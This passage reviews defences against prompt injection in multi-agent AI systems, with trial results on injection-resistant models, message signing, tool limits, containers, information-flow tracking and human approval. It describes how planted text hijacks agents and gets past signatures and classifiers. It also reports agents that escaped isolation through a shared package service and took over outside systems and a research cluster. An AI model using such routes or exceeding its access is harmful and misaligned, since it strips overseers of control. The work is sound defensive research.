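The proof for multi-CaMeL also covers only teams arranged as a tree, where every agent below the top has one parent. Claude Code's nested sub-agents are arranged roughly this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues think the method could extend to agents with several parents if each call started with a fresh context. Otherwise, an agent might carry untrusted text from one conversation into the next.

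Teams whose agents share memory, send messages in both directions or call each other in loops are harder to protect, because there may be no clear point at which one agent instructs another. The proof does not cover AutoGen's group chats, where every agent sees every reply, or the loop between a web agent and a code agent that Trail of Bits exploited. In Google's ADK repository, one agent started another by posting a public comment. An interpreter that checks only calls from parent to child would not have examined that comment.

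## Trials of other defences

A developer who does not want to rebuild a team of agents around multi-CaMeL can either use models that resist planted text or limit what the agents can do after reading it. Researchers have tested both approaches, though mostly on single agents.

### Models trained to resist injection

AI companies train their models to ignore instructions planted in documents and tool results. The security company Gray Swan tested this training in a public competition, which Dziemian and colleagues describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models.

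Participants planted text in something the agent would read, such as an email, a code file or a web page. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action they had to cause. An outside attacker would usually lack this information. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the action and did not mention it in its final answer to the user.

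Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. Participants still successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

These rates understate the risk of a hijack. They leave out harmful actions that the agent disclosed to the user, and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. They also count every failed draft, but an attacker can discard those and plant only one that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again.

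Attack texts that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the texts that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. In a team of agents that run on different models, a text written to attack the most resistant model would therefore have a good chance of working on the rest.

Opus 4.5 would very probably have passed Triedman and colleagues' three-template test, so readers learn little from a report that an agent is resistant unless they also know how hard the testers tried to break it.

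Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks because participants knew so much about the target. A later result in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) contradicts this. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to write attacks. In a replica of the competition, it broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and completing their original task. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and OpenAI reports no loss of general ability.

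The same model did much worse in a test commissioned by a competitor. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 19% of indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access, compared with an average of 0.09% for Anthropic's latest models without extra checks. The testers, Trajectory Labs, used their own browser connection, so the test did not include every safeguard in the two companies' products. They had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model. The difference between 0.05% and 19% still shows that a model's resistance to one set of attacks does not reliably predict its resistance to another.

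Anthropic found a similar contrast in tests of Claude Fable 5.1. On a newer benchmark built from Gray Swan's competitions, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 9.2% for the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% for most others. But an automated attacker trained on the test scenarios, with 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 31 of them. Adding probes that scan for planted instructions reduced this to 18. Without probes, the attacker succeeded in only 7 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 5, a less expensive model, so a more capable model is not always more resistant to these attacks.

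### Four defences on a six-agent team

Paul and Nandy tested defences on a multi-agent system that analysed financial documents, with an orchestrator and separate agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tried 14 attack routes with 50 texts each, and counted an attack as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope.

The agents already had standing instructions to reject unauthorised requests. The researchers then added four defences, first separately and then together:

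- Message signing attached a cryptographic signature to each message, along with a record of the agents that had contributed to it. Agents quarantined unsigned messages.
- Boundary filters checked the format and length of each message, and a classifier looked for instructions in it.
- Role-limited tools gave each agent access only to the tools its job required, with the limits enforced outside the model.
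- Anomaly detection compared the messages with a graph of the expected communication between agents.

The table gives the attack success rate for each group of routes.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Boundary filters | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
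| Role-limited tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Attacks succeeded most often through tool outputs, and poisoned documents were the most successful single route, with a 48% success rate. According to the paper, the four defences together reduced the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

The last figure does not match the table. The four groups contain three, four, four and three routes, so the combined rate should be

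(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2%

The same calculation gives a rate of 31.2% without the defences, which matches the published figure. Some of the rates are also impossible if the researchers ran each text once. For instance, 1.2% of the 200 texts sent through messages between agents would be 2.4 successes. The defences probably stopped most of these attacks, but the exact rates are unreliable.

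The result may not hold for other models or attackers. Paul and Nandy tested three models from 2024 and, for each route, reported the highest rate among the three. They rewrote texts that failed against the standing instructions but did not adapt the texts to the four new defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed defences against prompt injection, so testing with a fixed set of texts tends to overstate protection.

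The defences added 225 milliseconds to a workflow that normally took 4.8 seconds. The filters' classifier had a false positive rate of 2.3%. If that rate applies independently to each message, about 30% of workflows with 15 messages would have at least one false positive. Paul and Nandy do not report how many ordinary tasks the protected team completed.

### Signed messages and relayed text

Message signing had the largest effect on attacks between agents, but Paul and Nandy's explanation for this is weak. They argue that injected instructions cannot forge a valid signature. Signing would stop an outsider from inserting a message, but the attacker in their study controls only content that an agent reads. An agent that relays the attacker's text signs the message with its own valid key. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the general point that authentication establishes where something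 came from, not whether it is safe or correct.

The average success rate reported for the four message attacks with signing, 2.8%, is also hard to explain. The paper credits signing with preventing three of the attacks. The fourth, in which an agent produces so much text that the receiver loses its standing instructions, succeeded 28% of the time without signing. If signing had no effect on it, the average would be at least 7%, even if the other three attacks never worked.

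The researchers may have inserted hostile messages directly, without valid signatures. In that case, they tested protection against impersonation, not laundering. Alternatively, the receiving agents may have used the record of contributors to reject anything that came from outside. Provenance would then be the useful defence, and the signature would only protect the record from tampering. The paper does not establish which explanation is right.

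A provenance record could stop a benign agent from relaying an attack if software enforced a rule based on it. For example, the rule might prevent the orchestrator from starting a code runner in response to a message that drew on an outside document. In Google's ADK repository, a signature would have confirmed that adk-bot posted the comment, while a full provenance record would have traced the text to a stranger's pull request. But the record has to include the right source from the start. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that none of the systems it surveyed adequately specified how to assign provenance, including for text from upstream agents.

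### Limits on tools

Limits on tools take effect when an agent tries to carry out the harmful action, so they can work even if every model has accepted the attacker's text. In Paul and Nandy's tests, role limits reduced the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 43% to 34% and of attacks through the orchestrator's coordination from 28% to 16%, but had no effect on the other two groups of attacks. Paul and Nandy report that the limits stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, so the remaining attacks must have worked in other ways, such as by misusing permitted tools or corrupting reports.

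Role limits would not stop the false-error attack, because running code is ComputerTerminal's job. Limits set for each task could stop it, since summarising a document does not normally require a code runner. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of limit on a single agent running GPT-4o. At the start of each AgentDojo task, the model removed the tools it predicted the task would not need. Successful attacks fell from 152 to 20.

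An attacker can still misuse any tool the task needs, such as the email tool when the user has asked the agent to send a message. The agent also becomes less adaptable. For example, a team that gave up its code runner at the start could not write a program to convert an attachment that turned out to be unreadable.

Choosing the right limits is also difficult. A developer can list the permissions a phone app needs in advance because the app has a fixed purpose, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent's task arrives in ordinary language and may change as the work proceeds.

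### Containers

A container limits the damage once the attacker's code is running, but it does not protect the data inside. Cutting off the container's internet access would make that data much harder to steal, but the agents could no longer search the web or download software.

Developers therefore tend to allow some connections, and these can undermine the container. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an incident during OpenAI's internal training and tests, in which agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate and get around network restrictions. The agents then compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them, and OpenAI had disabled some of the models' safeguards. A hijacked agent could exploit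 the same kind of service.

The studies of hijacking do not measure how much damage containers prevent. A container's value depends mainly on what the developer puts inside it and which outside services the agents can reach.

### Information-flow tracking

Information-flow tracking takes effect after an agent reads a text and before it acts on it. Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a system that labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When an agent reads new data, FIDES updates the labels on the agent's context, which is all the text the model has in front of it. Only people allowed to read both the existing context and the new data may read the combined context, and a single untrusted item makes the whole context untrusted. Software then checks the labels before each tool call and blocks calls that break a policy.

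Like CaMeL, FIDES keeps untrusted results in variables hidden from the planning model and has a second model answer questions about them. It can restrict those answers, for example to yes or no. FIDES chooses each step after the previous result instead of writing its program in advance as CaMeL does.

This design could block a false error while still allowing some adaptation. For example, the orchestrator might ask whether a file had opened, and the attacker could make the answer "no" but could not add a suggestion to run the file. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests, so their results do not show how well this would work.

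On the same tests in which 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 succeeded against FIDES without policy checks, and none broke the policies when the checks were on. The researchers excluded some cases that the benchmark counted as successes but the policies allowed, such as sending a Slack message that contained no web address or private data. They also labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a developer would not know in advance which fields an attacker will use.

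The policies made the agents much less useful. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, using GPT-4o.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES completed 50% of tasks on average, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Costa and colleagues emphasise that this was about 8 percentage points more than an ordinary agent completed with the same checks. Using a better model, OpenAI's o1, recovered part of the loss, raising FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Other losses were intentional, because the policies blocked tasks that required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

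To protect a team of agents, the labels would have to accompany every message. Nobody can reliably tell which inputs influenced a model's output, so each output has to carry the labels of all its inputs. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that this leads to "label explosion". In a group chat where every agent sees every reply, one web page could quickly make every agent's context untrusted. Even if labels stop a planted text from causing a forbidden tool call, the text can still distort a summary.

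### Human approval

Human approval also takes effect just before a tool call, but it depends on the person recognising the danger. Anthropic studied this with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

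The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. But Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts in practice. They are more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of them. Users may therefore consider a few broad questions more carefully than a prompt for every command.

People did better in a simulation of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent that proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Those who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, spending an average of 142 seconds on the decisions.

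The prompts in Yan's study described actions in plain language, and the session was short. Some of the unwanted actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of these participants approved. No attacker tried to make the actions look reasonable, so the study does not show how well people would detect a hijack.

Letting people set rules in advance gave weaker protection. Participants who set rules blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. For 114 of their 140 rules, they chose to have the agent ask each time, and they then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions it asked about.

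Approval prompts often don't give users enough information to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, of which 105 involved user review. In 80 cases, the user had allowed actions without being asked, and 31 involved uninformative prompts. A prompt may show a script's name but not what the script will do. In the false-error attack, a user could see a routine request to open an attachment by running it.

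Automated review can reduce approval prompts. Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier to check each tool call, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the researchers showed to the testers. In the Trajectory Labs test, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against the Claude models with auto mode on. Codex's equivalent reduced the injection success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%.

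Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval, but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands and wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. In his example, a software package's setup instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package. The command looks like a normal part of testing, so he does not see how a classifier could recognise the theft. He therefore prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

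### The case for enforced limits

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that agent security is a systems problem. They recommend that developers treat the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program, which can request any action but cannot set its own permissions, and that separate software check every action against an explicit policy.

They analysed eleven attacks on real products and found that each involved a failure to control where information went. They chose the cases and diagnosed the failures after the attacks, so the analysis does not test whether their proposals would have worked. Their argument about tightening a policy does not depend on those cases. If the software enforces a policy correctly, removing a permission cannot allow an action that was previously forbidden. Retraining a model gives no such assurance, because it might fix one weakness and introduce another.

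### The case for relying on better models

The strongest argument for better models is that security often depends on judgements about meaning that are hard to express as fixed rules, such as whether a payment fits the user's request or whether a document is sensitive. Christodorescu and colleagues acknowledge that turning ordinary language into a reliable policy is an unsolved problem, and that existing systems usually leave the translation to a model without checking the result. Simple rules avoid relying on a model but can block a lot of useful work, as the FIDES results show.

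Models are also improving quickly. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. If training keeps reducing successful attacks without making agents less useful, developers will have good reason to prefer it to strict limits. Better judgment could also help with forged records, which can mislead a team of agents without causing any forbidden action.

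This is a good reason to use the most resistant models available, but a weaker reason to rely on them alone. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the ordinary forged correction in 172 of 180 Codex trials, so training it to resist planted instructions evidently did not stop it from accepting false records. Persistent attackers can also test many texts in private and plant only the one that works.

The injection tests of newer models mostly measure how a model responds to hostile text it reads directly. An orchestrator often sees only a sub-agent's report, and in OMNI-LEAK a weaker sub-agent's paraphrase got some attacks past Claude Sonnet 4. A low attack success rate in a single-agent test therefore does not show that a model can safely supervise other agents.
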